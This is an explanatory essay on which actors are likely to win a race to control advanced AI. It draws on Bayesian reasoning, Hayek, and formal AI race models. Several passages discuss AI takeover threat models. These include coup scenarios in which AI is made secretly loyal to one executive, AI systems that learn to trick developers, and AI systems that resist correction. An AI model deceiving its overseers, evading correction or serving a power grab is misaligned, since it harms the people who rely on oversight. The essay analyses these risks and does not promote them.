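# Which actors win races to concentrate control of advanced AI

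## What is the argument about who wins control of advanced AI?

Advanced AI here means artificial intelligence that outperforms the best human experts at work such as weapons design, strategic planning, hacking and AI research. Experts disagree about whether such systems will arrive soon, or at all. Some people who expect them believe the best future could come from letting one well-intentioned group gain control of them, and would take extra risks to help that group. One objection is that if the struggle for control favours secrecy, ruthlessness (a willingness to harm or deceive others, or break agreements with them, to win) and a tolerance of danger, the winner may be very unlike the group its supporters had in mind.

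### The bet on one group

Suppose a donor's favoured group is an AI company that the donor believes is more honest and public-spirited than its rivals. A donation would help the company lead, but it would also push the rivals to hurry, and hurried developers make more mistakes. The donor gives anyway, reasoning that a much better future if things go well justifies a somewhat higher chance of catastrophe.

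The philosopher William MacAskill gives the theoretical case for such bets in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In his model, the value of the future is the product of how well people handle several independent challenges, so a near-zero score on any one brings the total close to zero. With two challenges, each with an even chance of full success or total failure, different people handling them independently would get both right 25 per cent of the time. A single decision-maker who gets either both right or both wrong would succeed 50 per cent of the time, and would still do better than independent handling with only a 40 per cent chance of success. With ten challenges, that 40 per cent compares with about a one in a thousand chance that people working independently would get them all right.

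MacAskill does not conclude that people should try to put someone in control. He lists reasons against it, including that grabbing influence is uncooperative and that people should doubt how well they would act once they had it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, rejects a related argument for seeking power. According to that argument, if only a narrow range of futures captures most of the possible value, and other people will never come to hold the right values, then seeking power for one's own values seems to be the only way to reach one of those futures. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject it mainly because they think more is at stake in worlds where careful reflection does lead many people to agree on values.

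Both lines of thought describe what a good group could do with control, but neither gives the chance that it gets control, and the value of betting on the group depends heavily on that chance. Some invented figures for the donor's choice show how much. Without the donation, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and can then expect a future worth 20 points out of 100, so its prospects are worth 18. The donation cuts the chance of avoiding catastrophe to 80 per cent, but a future under the favoured group is worth 60. If the group is sure to win, the bet is worth 48 and the donor should make it. If the group wins only one time in five, and its rivals would deliver a future worth 5, the bet is worth less than 13. On these figures, the bet is worth making only if the favoured group has at least about a one-in-three chance of winning.

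### The five premises

The reply to the bet runs in five steps, of which the last is the conclusion:

1. Someone can gain a decisive advantage, a lead in AI large enough for its holder to impose its will on everyone else.
2. The contenders (the people, companies, factions and states that could win that lead) differ in their values and in the methods they are willing to use.
3. Certain methods, such as skipping safety tests, hiding progress or breaking agreements, raise a contender's chance of winning.
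4. Contenders who use those methods tend to have worse values.
5. So the likely winner is worse than the favoured group.

On a loose reading, premise 5 is almost trivial. Supporters favour a group because they think it is better than the rest, so if ten contenders had equal chances, the winner would be worse than their favourite nine times in ten. Premises 3 and 4 support the stronger claim that the winner is likely to be worse than a contender picked at random. That claim should trouble a donor who has already allowed for long odds, because it implies that the odds are longer than they look and that the rivals who win instead are worse than the average rival.

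The stronger claim needs more than premises 3 and 4, however. Even if cutting corners helps contenders win and is more common among those with worse values, those contenders might also be less competent or attract less talent and money, which could cancel out the advantage.

Premise 4 is also open to doubt because a person's methods may not reflect their goals. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, first posted in January 2025, Tom Davidson writes that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on their drive to cooperate and to respect law, property and freedom, and only somewhat on their long-term goals. A person could want an excellent world for everybody and still lie to get the power to build it.

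The five premises apply even to a donor who judges character perfectly, because knowing which contender is best does nothing to make it win. Supporters may well misjudge their favourite too, but that is a separate objection. Althaus and Baumann (2020) point out in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that many dictators successfully passed themselves off as selfless visionaries.

### What a decisive advantage is, and who would hold it

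The usual term in the literature is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Decisive strategic advantage*, an online reference entry on the EA Forum, defines it as strategic superiority sufficient for complete world domination, and adds that it depends on the holder's situation. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The advantage depends on the gap between the leader and everyone else, so a very powerful AI system doesn't give a company a decisive advantage if its rivals have equally powerful systems.

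Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how such a gap could open. Once AI outperforms human experts at AI research, the leading project can use its own systems to improve the next ones, which widens its lead over projects that started slightly behind. They estimate that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain, each working around the clock. The leader could direct that labour at weapons, hacking or political strategy. It might not have to fight. MacAskill suggests that superintelligent labour could quickly make up more than 99 per cent of the economy, and controlling that labour might be enough of an advantage.

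A single contender might not get so far ahead. Forethought's essay on better futures itself notes that firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan hold essential or near-essential parts of the chip supply chain. Chip factories take a long time to build, so those countries would have real bargaining power in the early stages. In the path to extreme concentration of power that Hadshar sketched in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, a mixture of AI companies, chip suppliers and their governments pulled ahead. Those actors would still have to settle which of them was in charge.

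However, a contender does not have to get ahead of the whole world at once. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the risk of a coup is much higher if a single project leads, but still serious if several projects are similarly strong, because an executive or official needs only enough of an advantage to take over one state. If that state is far ahead of all others in AI, whoever controls it could extend their control to the rest of the world.

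That route shows that the contest for control has two stages, building the strongest AI and commanding it. Commanding it means being the person or body whose orders it follows. MacAskill observes that any project building superintelligence must decide what chain of command the system answers to, and that the most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say. Other people have good reason to contest that arrangement. In one scenario in Forethought's coups report, a head of state who has built none of the AI insists, during a stand-off with a rival power, that the army's new robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and in some circumstances the robots will carry out his illegal orders. In another scenario, a chief executive tells the company's AI workforce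 to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to the chief executive alone, taking command from colleagues who did as much of the building.

The two stages draw different entrants. Research talent, money and computing power matter most in the first, while legal authority, position and skill at internal politics matter more in the second. A donor who looked only at the race between laboratories could therefore back a group of gifted and scrupulous engineers that wins the first stage but loses the second.

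### Selection, incentives and the effect of power

People who worry about bad winners often run together three different claims.

First, the contest selects bad contenders. If a showroom manager promotes whoever sells most, and sales staff who exaggerate sell more, the exaggerators will run the place after a few years, even though nobody's character has changed. This is a selection effect, in which contenders with a certain trait win more often, so the winner is more likely to have it.

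The second claim is that the contest makes contenders behave badly, whatever they were like before. This is an incentive effect. Similarly, when a few drivers in a traffic jam start using the hard shoulder, law-abiding drivers who see them get ahead begin to do the same.

The third claim is that holding power changes the winner. For example, a considerate neighbour might become chair of the residents' association, keep the post for ten years because no one else wants it, and end up treating the repair fund as his own.

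All three explanations can be true together, but each undermines the bet on a favoured group in a different way. If selection is at work, the group loses to somebody worse. Under an incentive effect, it may win, but by then it is no longer the group its supporters chose. The effect of power would threaten even a group that was given control without a contest. Screening leaders for dangerous traits helps with selection, agreements that reduce competitive pressure help with incentives, and limits on what the winner may do help with the effect of power. A ruthless person at the top is consistent with all three explanations, so telling them apart requires information about what the contenders, including the losers, were like beforehand.

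The argument about contests includes only selection and incentives. The effect of power on the winner is separate and could strengthen or weaken the conclusion. In an essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that we should worry about the average human who would actually seize power, who is likelier than most to have dark traits (narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism). He thinks this selection effect "could be very strong". But he adds that such people often treat others badly because they gain something by it. A ruler with unchallenged power and material abundance has less to gain, and might behave better once secure. This would not apply to cruelty for its own sake, or to revenge. Davidson offers these as considered guesses and has no data on rulers in such a position, since there have been none.

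### Where the argument comes from

The best-known earlier version of the argument is about dictatorship. In *Why the Worst Get on Top*, a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) addressed readers who believed that a totalitarian state was dangerous only in the wrong hands, and who might be tempted to have good men set one up before bad men could. Although the chapter's epigraph is Lord Acton's maxim about the corrupting effect of power, most of Hayek's reasoning concerns incentives and selection. He argued that a totalitarian dictator soon has to choose between disregarding ordinary morals and failing, which creates an incentive to disregard them. There is also a selection effect, because unscrupulous people find that choice easier and so tend to succeed.

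Hayek supported this with two mechanisms. One is that a would-be dictator needs a large group of followers who agree on nearly everything, and Hayek gave three reasons why the best people will not supply it. First, educated people differ too much in their tastes and values, so a large uniform group forms around the lowest common denominator. Second, the leader adds docile and gullible people, who accept any creed they hear loudly and often enough. Third, people agree more readily on hatred of an enemy than on any positive task, so the leader finds them an enemy. The other mechanism is that a totalitarian state needs staff to spy, deceive and intimidate. Decent people avoid those jobs, so the readiness to do bad things becomes "a path to promotion and power".

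The first mechanism applies poorly to AI. A laboratory does not need a mass movement, and a ruler whose AI systems replace soldiers and officials may need few followers. The second applies better, at least as long as the contest involves dirty work. Supporters of the bet could cite Hayek's concession that one might expect a better type of leader if the regime changed without violence. If he was right, the winner's character depends partly on how violent the contest is. Hayek argued from the cases of Germany, Italy and Russia, and did not count how often decent people had won.

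David Althaus and Tobias Baumann applied this worry to advanced technology. They argued that people with strong dark traits often rise to power, perhaps because they crave it and perhaps because the traits help them get it. They also expected such leaders to ignore warning signs and omit precautions in an AI project. They acknowledged that it is hard to judge the personality of dead rulers, and that historians may look harder for malice in leaders who did great harm.

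Forethought's coups report, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to seize power with AI, because they could give orders to powerful systems, shape whom the systems obey, or shut others out of using them. This supports premise 1 but leaves open whether the worse people in those positions are the ones who would win.

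### Which question tests which premise

| Part of the argument | Where the test comes |
|---|---|
| Premise 1: a decisive advantage is attainable | An assumption behind all the later questions |
| Premise 2: contenders differ in values and methods | "What has competition among AI companies rewarded so far?" |
| Premise 3: certain methods raise the chance of winning | "Does a race favour the developer who takes fewer precautions?", "Does winner-take-all competition favour those who accept more risk?" and "Does secrecy help a contender win?"; "Does needing other people's help hold ruthless contenders back?" looks for a limit |
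| Premise 4: those methods go with worse values | "Do ruthless people rise to power more often?" |
| Premise 5: the likely winner is worse than the favoured group | "What does winning reveal about the winner's values?" |
| The gap between building the AI and commanding it | "Do the people who start a decisive project keep control of it?" |
| The bet itself, set against a future in which many groups keep power | "Does the argument defeat the case for betting on one group?" |

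## What does winning reveal about the winner's values?

While a contest for control is still running, a donor can only estimate what the contenders are like, including how likely each is to be ruthless. Once one of them wins, the donor should revise that estimate to the probability that a contender is ruthless given that it won. The donor can calculate this probability before the contest ends if they know certain other quantities.

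### The arithmetic

Bayes' rule does this job, and it is simplest when written in odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) defines the odds of a claim as the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse with a 7/12 chance of winning has odds of 7 to 5. When new evidence comes in,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that a contender is ruthless and the evidence is that the contender won, so the ratio is a ruthless contender's chance of winning divided by a scrupulous one's.

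Suppose, to use invented numbers, that two contenders in ten are ruthless and that each of them is three times as likely to win as a scrupulous one. This is like a raffle in which each ruthless contender holds three tickets and each scrupulous contender holds one. The ruthless hold 6 of the 14 tickets, so the probability that the winner is ruthless is 43 per cent. Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* uses the same numbers for a medical test. One patient in five is ill and the ill are three times as likely as the healthy to test positive, so a patient who tests positive is still more likely to be healthy than ill.

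A threefold advantage more than doubles the chance of a ruthless winner, but a scrupulous winner is still more likely. The favoured group's own chance falls from one in ten to one in fourteen, a small loss from an already low chance. The loss is much larger against a single ruthless rival with the same advantage, where the group's chance falls from one in two to one in four. The donor in the earlier example needed a chance of about one in three, so the rival's advantage would make backing the group a bad bet.

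Contests often have several stages, so a modest advantage at each one can compound into a large one. A contender might first have to rise to the top of a company, then take the company into the lead, then secure command of the AI it builds. Suppose the odds that a contender is ruthless start at 1 to 4. If ruthlessness helps enough to double those odds at each stage, they reach 8 to 4, which is a 67 per cent probability that the winner is ruthless.

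The multiplication is valid only if each stage doubles the odds among the contenders who got through the stage before, and it may not. For example, people who have survived two rounds of company politics may be good at spotting a liar. Some stages can also lower the odds. After two doublings and a halving, the odds are 2 to 4, or 33 per cent.

If ruthless and scrupulous contenders are equally likely to win, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that the winner is ruthless is 20 per cent, the same as before the contest. If the ruthless are half as likely to win, that probability falls to 11 per cent, and winning is evidence that the winner is scrupulous. The second case is plausible. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that movements willing to use any means also tend to do bad science, citing Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, which failed partly because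 the Nazis rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". But it also points out that the Nazis built the V-2 rocket and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons. Fanatical regimes can allow their engineers a freedom of thought that they deny to everyone else.

The ratio can also fall to 1 because everyone copies the ruthless contenders. Suppose skipping safety tests helps so much that every scrupulous contender reluctantly does it too. The winner will certainly have skipped them, but the losers will have too, so we can't infer from the victory what the winner was like beforehand. A strong incentive effect can therefore weaken the selection effect, and an observer who sees only the winner's conduct could easily mistake one for the other.

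The starting share of ruthless contenders matters as much as their advantage, as these further invented cases show.

| Share of contenders who are ruthless | Half as likely to win | Equally likely | Three times as likely | Eight times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 3 per cent | 5 per cent | 14 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 11 per cent | 20 per cent | 43 per cent | 67 per cent |
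| 50 per cent | 33 per cent | 50 per cent | 75 per cent | 89 per cent |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who disagree about how probable a claim was at the start can still agree about how well it predicts the evidence. Similarly, a cynic and an optimist about AI executives may never agree on the starting probability, which sets the row, but they could look at the same contests and agree on a column. Hayek wrote that unscrupulous people are more likely to succeed in a society moving towards totalitarianism, which in effect puts such a society in a column to the right of "equally likely", though he did not say how far.

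### Who enters the contest

The starting share depends on who chooses to compete, and contenders are not a random sample of the people who could. Someone who would be happy to share power has less to gain from sole control, and may think it wrong to seek it. If 5 per cent of the people with the talent and money to compete are ruthless, and they are five times as likely as the others to enter, about 21 per cent of contenders will be ruthless. The threefold advantage in the contest itself then raises the probability that the winner is ruthless to 44 per cent.

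Selection also happens at the end of the race. A group might build the strongest AI in the world and then hand command of it to an elected body or share it with its rivals. That group could have taken sole control but didn't, so it won't be among the winners. The restraint that makes a group seem safe to trust with sole control therefore also makes it less likely to end up with it. A donor who would be content to see the group share power can welcome that, but the donor's figures for the group's rule are then for a future that probably won't happen.

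Fear works against self-selection, since people who want nobody to have a weapon may build it because they expect someone worse to build it first. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction of unprecedented power, and at first vowed to keep it to himself. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, and this started Britain's atomic project. Later he decided that he had overestimated the German threat, and left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb. If many people are like Rotblat, joining out of fear and leaving early because of their scruples, the participants may look quite decent at the start of a race and less so near the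 end.

Self-selection can go wrong even when nobody involved has bad values. Bostrom and colleagues show this with a model of what they call the unilateralist's curse. Everyone in a group wants what is best for all, and each person can take some action alone. Each independently estimates the action's value, with random errors. If the action is actually harmful, it will still happen if just one person overestimates its value enough. In one case, where the harm is as large as the typical error, a single person would wrongly go ahead about 16 per cent of the time, but with four people the chance that at least one does so is about 50 per cent.

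This reasoning applies to several well-meaning groups, each deciding whether to make a bid for control. The group that goes first is likely to be the one that most overrates the idea, so its supporters may have backed the most overconfident of the altruists. The model fits imperfectly because it assumes that the action has the same value whoever takes it, while each group presumably thinks that control would be better in its own hands. That difference probably makes matters worse, since every group may be tempted to overestimate how well it would use control.

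In principle, each group can correct for this problem by asking what the action would be worth if everyone else had considered it and declined, and then requiring a higher estimate before going ahead. In a worked example where a person alone should act on any estimate above zero, Bostrom and colleagues find that the threshold should rise to 0.54 with two people and to 1 with four. But in a contest for control, this only helps if all the contenders do it. If only the thoughtful groups raise their thresholds, they drop out, and the remaining contenders are groups that never considered they might be wrong.

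### Davidson's comparison of human and AI takeover

Tom Davidson's Forethought essay *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* applies this kind of reasoning to AI most explicitly. He asks whether a person using AI to take over the world would be worse than an AI system taking over by itself.

Davidson first compares averages, and expects the average AI system to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does. He thinks people fall well short of those standards because of what they have been rewarded for. Human evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and selfishness often still benefits people because nobody can read their thoughts or watch them all day. Developers choose what to reward in an AI system, can monitor it far more closely, and train it extensively to be kind and honest.

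He admits two weaknesses in this. Future systems will do much more of their training on automated tasks that reward getting the job done, and developers may accidentally reward systems for tricking them. The second weakness is serious because a system that had only learned to please its assessors would behave about as nicely in training as a system with good values. The likelihood ratio in the odds rule would then be close to 1, and developers would learn almost nothing from the nice behaviour about which system they have.

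Davidson argues that we should compare the people who would actually seize power with the AI systems that would, rather than compare averages, because neither the average person nor the average AI system will take over the world.

AI systems can have better values than humans on average but worse values among those that seize power. Davidson draws two bell curves of how good people's and AI systems' values might be, with a line marking how bad the values must be before their owner seizes power. In an invented example, human values average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of people score between 40 and 60. AI values average 60, but with a standard deviation of 30, because people know much less about how future systems will turn out. If anyone scoring below 30 would seize power, the humans below that line average about 26 and the AI systems average about 14. The AI systems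 that take over are worse, despite the higher overall average, because AI values are more spread out.

Davidson is also pessimistic about human winners. People vary enormously in how moral they are, and he expects the race for control to favour those with dark traits, though how well such traits predict power in practice is an empirical question. He thinks an AI system is less likely than a human to be sadistic or vengeful.

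A wide spread of values matters just as much in a contest among humans. If all the contenders had similar values, it would hardly matter which of them won. The more their values differ, the more damage a bad filter can do. People who favour betting on one group do so because they think the differences are large, so they can't easily answer this concern by denying that the contenders differ.

### What seizing power shows, and what it doesn't

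Davidson says the line on his graph is "not quite the right way to think about it", because the line sorts people by their goals, and he thinks their drive to cooperate matters more. "All consequentialists want to take over!" he writes. A consequentialist judges actions only by their results, and control of the world would help them bring about whatever results they want. Someone with good goals therefore has a motive to take over, just as a tyrant does, and if they hold back, it is because they follow a rule against taking what isn't theirs.

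Davidson concludes that an AI takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the system cooperative and willing to accept correction, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good goals, because they could fail at the first and succeed at the second. He also thinks an AI able to seize power would be too competent to make enormous blunders. For these two reasons, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

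In the earlier illustration, a threefold advantage raises the chance of ruthless methods from 20 to 43 per cent. If half of the ruthless contenders have bad final goals, compared with a fifth of the scrupulous ones, then 26 per cent of contenders have bad goals before the contest, and the chance that the winner does is 33 per cent. Knowing that a contender won more than doubles the probability that it uses ruthless methods, but raises the probability that it has bad goals by only about a quarter.

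The size of the gap depends on how strongly ruthless methods correlate with bad goals. If nine in ten ruthless contenders had bad goals and only one in ten scrupulous contenders did, 26 per cent of all contenders would again have bad goals, but the chance that the winner had them would be 44 per cent. If methods and goals were unrelated, that chance would stay at 26 per cent however much ruthlessness helped.

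Davidson makes the correction for AI systems, and it is probably weaker for people. Training an AI to cooperate is partly separate from training it to have good goals, so one can fail without the other. In people, cooperation and good goals often have a common source. Someone who feels little for others will find it easier to cheat them while seeking power and to neglect them after gaining it. Davidson's remarks about dark traits point in this direction, although he does not say how much of his correction would still apply to people.

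### The idealist who breaks every rule

The founder of an AI company might sincerely want everyone on Earth to live a long and free life, but still lie to investors, hide a breakthrough from regulators and break a promise to rivals to slow down, reasoning each time that a worse person will otherwise get there first. If this founder wins, the winner is ruthless by the argument about contests, but has very good goals.

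A founder could lie for idealistic reasons, so methods can only tend to reflect values. Outsiders can't tell such an idealist from a fraud who wants power for its own sake, because the fraud would give the same speeches and the same excuses for the same lies. How the founder acted when honesty was a disadvantage would be better evidence than speeches, but in this case it fits the idealist and the fraud equally well.

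Even if a donor could verify that an actor was sincere, that would not show that the actor's values were good. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as people who are absolutely certain, divide humanity into the good and the irredeemably evil, and are willing to use any means. It argues that many of them do not have especially strong dark personality traits, commit atrocities out of real moral conviction, and would die for the cause. It also argues that Hitler, Lenin and Mao were probably fanatics years before they held power. Hitler set out his racial doctrine and his case for violence in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, and Lenin was calling for a bloody war of extermination in 1906. If that is right, power alone did not cause their cruelty in office, and people who read what they wrote had some warning.

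The imagined founder has only one of the three features, the willingness to use any means. The story involves no hatred, and strong convictions do not have to lead to such methods. Martin Luther King's views were radical for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, worked with people of other races and opposed violence.

Still, breaking every rule to reach a goal suggests considerable certainty about that goal. A founder who seriously thought "I might be wrong about what people need" would have a reason to keep some promises and leave some rivals in place, so that somebody could correct the mistake. A founder who has removed every such check either never had that thought or didn't act on it. This makes Davidson's correction less comforting than it first looks. Even if winning reveals only an unwillingness to cooperate, and nothing about goals, that unwillingness is dangerous in someone with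 a decisive advantage, because any error in their plans, however well meant, will remain until they choose to notice it.

### What would have to be measured

The argument carries weight against betting on one group only if ruthless methods substantially raise the chance of winning and correlate fairly strongly with bad values. If either link is weak, we should expect the winner's values to be much like the average contender's. Unwillingness to accept correction is a separate reason for some worry, but that worry also depends on the link between ruthless methods and winning.

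Lists of ruthless winners do not establish that link, though people often cite them as proof. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 57 per cent of the Americans who died in 2000 were aged 75 or over, but only about 8 per cent of Americans in that age group died that year. Similarly, most conquerors may have been ruthless even though very few ruthless people conquer anything. That comparison also omits how often scrupulous people win. If 60 per cent of past winners were ruthless and so were 60 per cent of all competitors, ruthlessness made no difference. If only 20 per cent of competitors were ruthless, they were six times as likely to win as the others. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the losers' characters, but losers usually leave thinner records.

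The link between methods and values is even harder to measure, because observers tend to infer people's values from their methods. If a historian calls a ruler wicked because he broke treaties, that ruler can't then count as evidence that wicked rulers break treaties. A fair test needs separate evidence of what people want, such as how they treat those who can neither help nor harm them.

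## Does a race favour the developer who takes fewer precautions?

Skipping precautions is the easiest ruthless method to model formally. A developer that does less safety work can spend the time, staff and computing power on getting ahead, but careless developers will win more often only if some of their rivals keep their precautions. Most models of AI races instead treat all developers as alike and show how a race can make every one of them careless.

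### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and some maximum, m. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. The probability that this AI works as intended is the winning team's s, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

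Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's win. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, m, determines how much carelessness helps a team. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. That is enough to overtake almost any rival when m is 1, but when m is 5 it is only a fifth of the range of capability, so the more capable team usually wins.

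Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader's is higher than the second team's by an amount Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can, but if it is too safe, the second team can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the second team. Overtaking therefore pays only if

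s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > Δ/e.

The leader can raise its safety to Δ/e without tempting the second team to overtake it, and it has no reason to choose a lower level. If Δ/e is 1 or more, the leader takes every precaution.

For example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, and there is a 75 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5 instead, the second team could win with a safety of just under 0.3. That would be worth about 0.3 to the second team, compared with 0.1 if it let the leader win. With the same lead but an enmity of 0.2, the leader's safety is 1 and there is no risk of disaster. The two cases differ only in how much the teams mind losing to each other.

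Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used this result to study a pledge by all developers to give away part of any enormous profits. Losing matters less if the winner has to give much of the prize to good causes, so the pledge works like a reduction in enmity. Suppose the teams with an enmity of 0.8 each pledge half the prize to causes towards which their enmity is only 0.2. On Bova and colleagues' formula, their effective enmity falls to 0.44, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 can raise its safety from 0.25 to 0.45. The pledge works only if the teams expect the winner to pay, but a winner with a decisive advantage could refuse, and probably would if it were ruthless.

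### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know anyone's. A team could be ignorant of its own capability if it knew its budget and staff but had no idea how hard the problem was. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when m is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
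|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Only its own capability | 33 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Everyone's capability | 42 per cent | 67 per cent |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in this model. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The added danger matters to the team only if it would have won anyway, which becomes less likely as the number of teams grows. When all capabilities are public, extra teams tend to shrink the gap between the top two, so the leader has less room to take precautions and still win.

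Adding teams can also reduce the danger. If teams know only their own capability, those with low capability take the risks, and the winner is less likely to be one of them when there are more teams. With m at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1 per cent with five.

Knowing about capabilities increases the danger because teams can then judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take fewer precautions, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race was always safest when no team knew any team's capabilities, including its own. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capabilities or only their own depends on the enmity between them and on how much skill matters.

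### Who wins

The most capable team wins in all three versions of this model, so it doesn't show that careless teams win. When teams know only their own capability, no team takes more precautions than the winner, because weaker teams cut more corners to catch up and still lose. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players who were behind also chose the unsafe option more often. All the teams in the model have the same motives, so the race can't select for bad motives. The model shows an incentive effect, in which competition makes every team less safe than it would like to be.

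Even if some teams had more enmity than others, the race would not favour them when capabilities are public. A leader can match any cut in precautions its rival makes, stay ahead, and still be safer than the rival, so it never has a reason to give up the lead. But the leader's safety depends on the rival's enmity. A leader with no enmity that is 0.2 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 0.8 will win, but with a safety of only 0.25, which means a 75% chance that it causes a disaster.

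### A team that refuses to cut corners

A selection effect appears if one team keeps its precautions whatever its rivals do. The team might have promised a regulator that it would run certain tests, or think it wrong to risk other people's lives.

As an illustration, suppose that there are two teams, each with a capability equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to m, and that the careful team always spends f more on safety than the other. The careful team wins only if its capability is higher by more than f. On a square graph with one team's capability along each side, the combinations in which it wins form a triangle whose two shorter sides are m − f. Dividing the triangle's area by the square's gives the careful team's chance of winning:

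(1 − f/m)² ÷ 2

| Extra safety, f | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32 per cent | 41 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 0.5 | 13 per cent | 28 per cent | 41 per cent |

When f is 0.2, the careless team is about twice as likely to win as the careful one if m is 1, but only 1.2 times as likely if m is 5. When f is 0.5 and m is 1, it is seven times as likely. These are the likelihood ratios to use in Bayes' rule, and they depend heavily on how much time safety takes compared with how much the teams differ in skill. A careful team whose average capability was higher by f would win half the time.

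Careless winners are also more likely to cause a disaster and end up controlling nothing, which partly undoes the selection effect. If m is 1 and the two teams' safety levels are 0.8 and 0.6, the careful team wins 32 per cent of all races, but 39 per cent of those in which the winner's AI works. Disasters happen in about a third of races in this example.

### When careless developers pay for their own mistakes

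Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, studied a race in which a disaster hurts only the developer responsible. Two developers work through a fixed number of rounds. In each round, a developer can play SAFE, which costs a little and proceeds at normal speed, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and goes v times as fast. Each round brings in some revenue, and the first developer to finish collects a much larger prize. A developer that always plays UNSAFE has a probability p of losing everything. Its unsafe work may also be discovered in any round, and it then earns nothing that round because nobody uses its products.

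These developers tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more, so successful strategies spread through the population. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* instead work out the best response to their rivals.

If the prize is close and far larger than the revenue along the way, speed decides the outcome. Two developers who both play UNSAFE reach the prize v times sooner than two who play SAFE, but each keeps its winnings with probability 1 − p. Both are better off playing SAFE if p is greater than 1 − 1/v. But safe play spreads by imitation only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3v), because an UNSAFE developer that meets a SAFE one takes the whole prize.

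If UNSAFE developers work one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, UNSAFE play takes over, even though all developers would earn more if they all played SAFE. A method can therefore spread even when it gives its users a 70 per cent chance of losing everything. The first threshold would be lower if the comparison also counted harm to anyone other than the developers.

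This supports the premise that skipping precautions helps contenders win, but part of the support comes from the questionable assumption that a SAFE developer gets no prize even if its UNSAFE rival suffers a disaster. If the SAFE developer could carry on and win the prize, the second threshold would fall from 78 to 54 per cent by the same calculation.

A long race is different because revenue along the way matters more than the distant prize, and developers caught doing unsafe work lose revenue. In Han and colleagues' standard figures, each round brings in 4 units of revenue, safety costs 1 unit, and UNSAFE developers are one and a half times as fast. SAFE play spreads only when the risk of disaster is above about 64 per cent if unsafe work is never discovered, but it spreads even with no risk of disaster if the chance of discovery is 50 per cent in each round.

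Being caught cutting corners makes little difference to a developer in a short race, because it loses its revenue but can still win the prize. Even losing all its revenue in every later round would not change the result. Exposure would deter corner-cutting in a short race only if it slowed the developer down or disqualified it.

The pattern of competition matters too. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, 2020) simulated the same race on networks where a few developers have many competitors and most have few. Unsafe play became much rarer under almost all conditions, whereas arranging the developers on a regular grid changed very little. But the simulations had at least 100 developers, and only a handful of companies compete to build the most advanced AI, so the finding may not apply to them.

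All these results are about the methods developers use. Developers in the model switch between SAFE and UNSAFE according to which has the higher payoff, so we can't infer from the spread of unsafe play whether people with worse values are winning.

### When a disaster would hurt everyone

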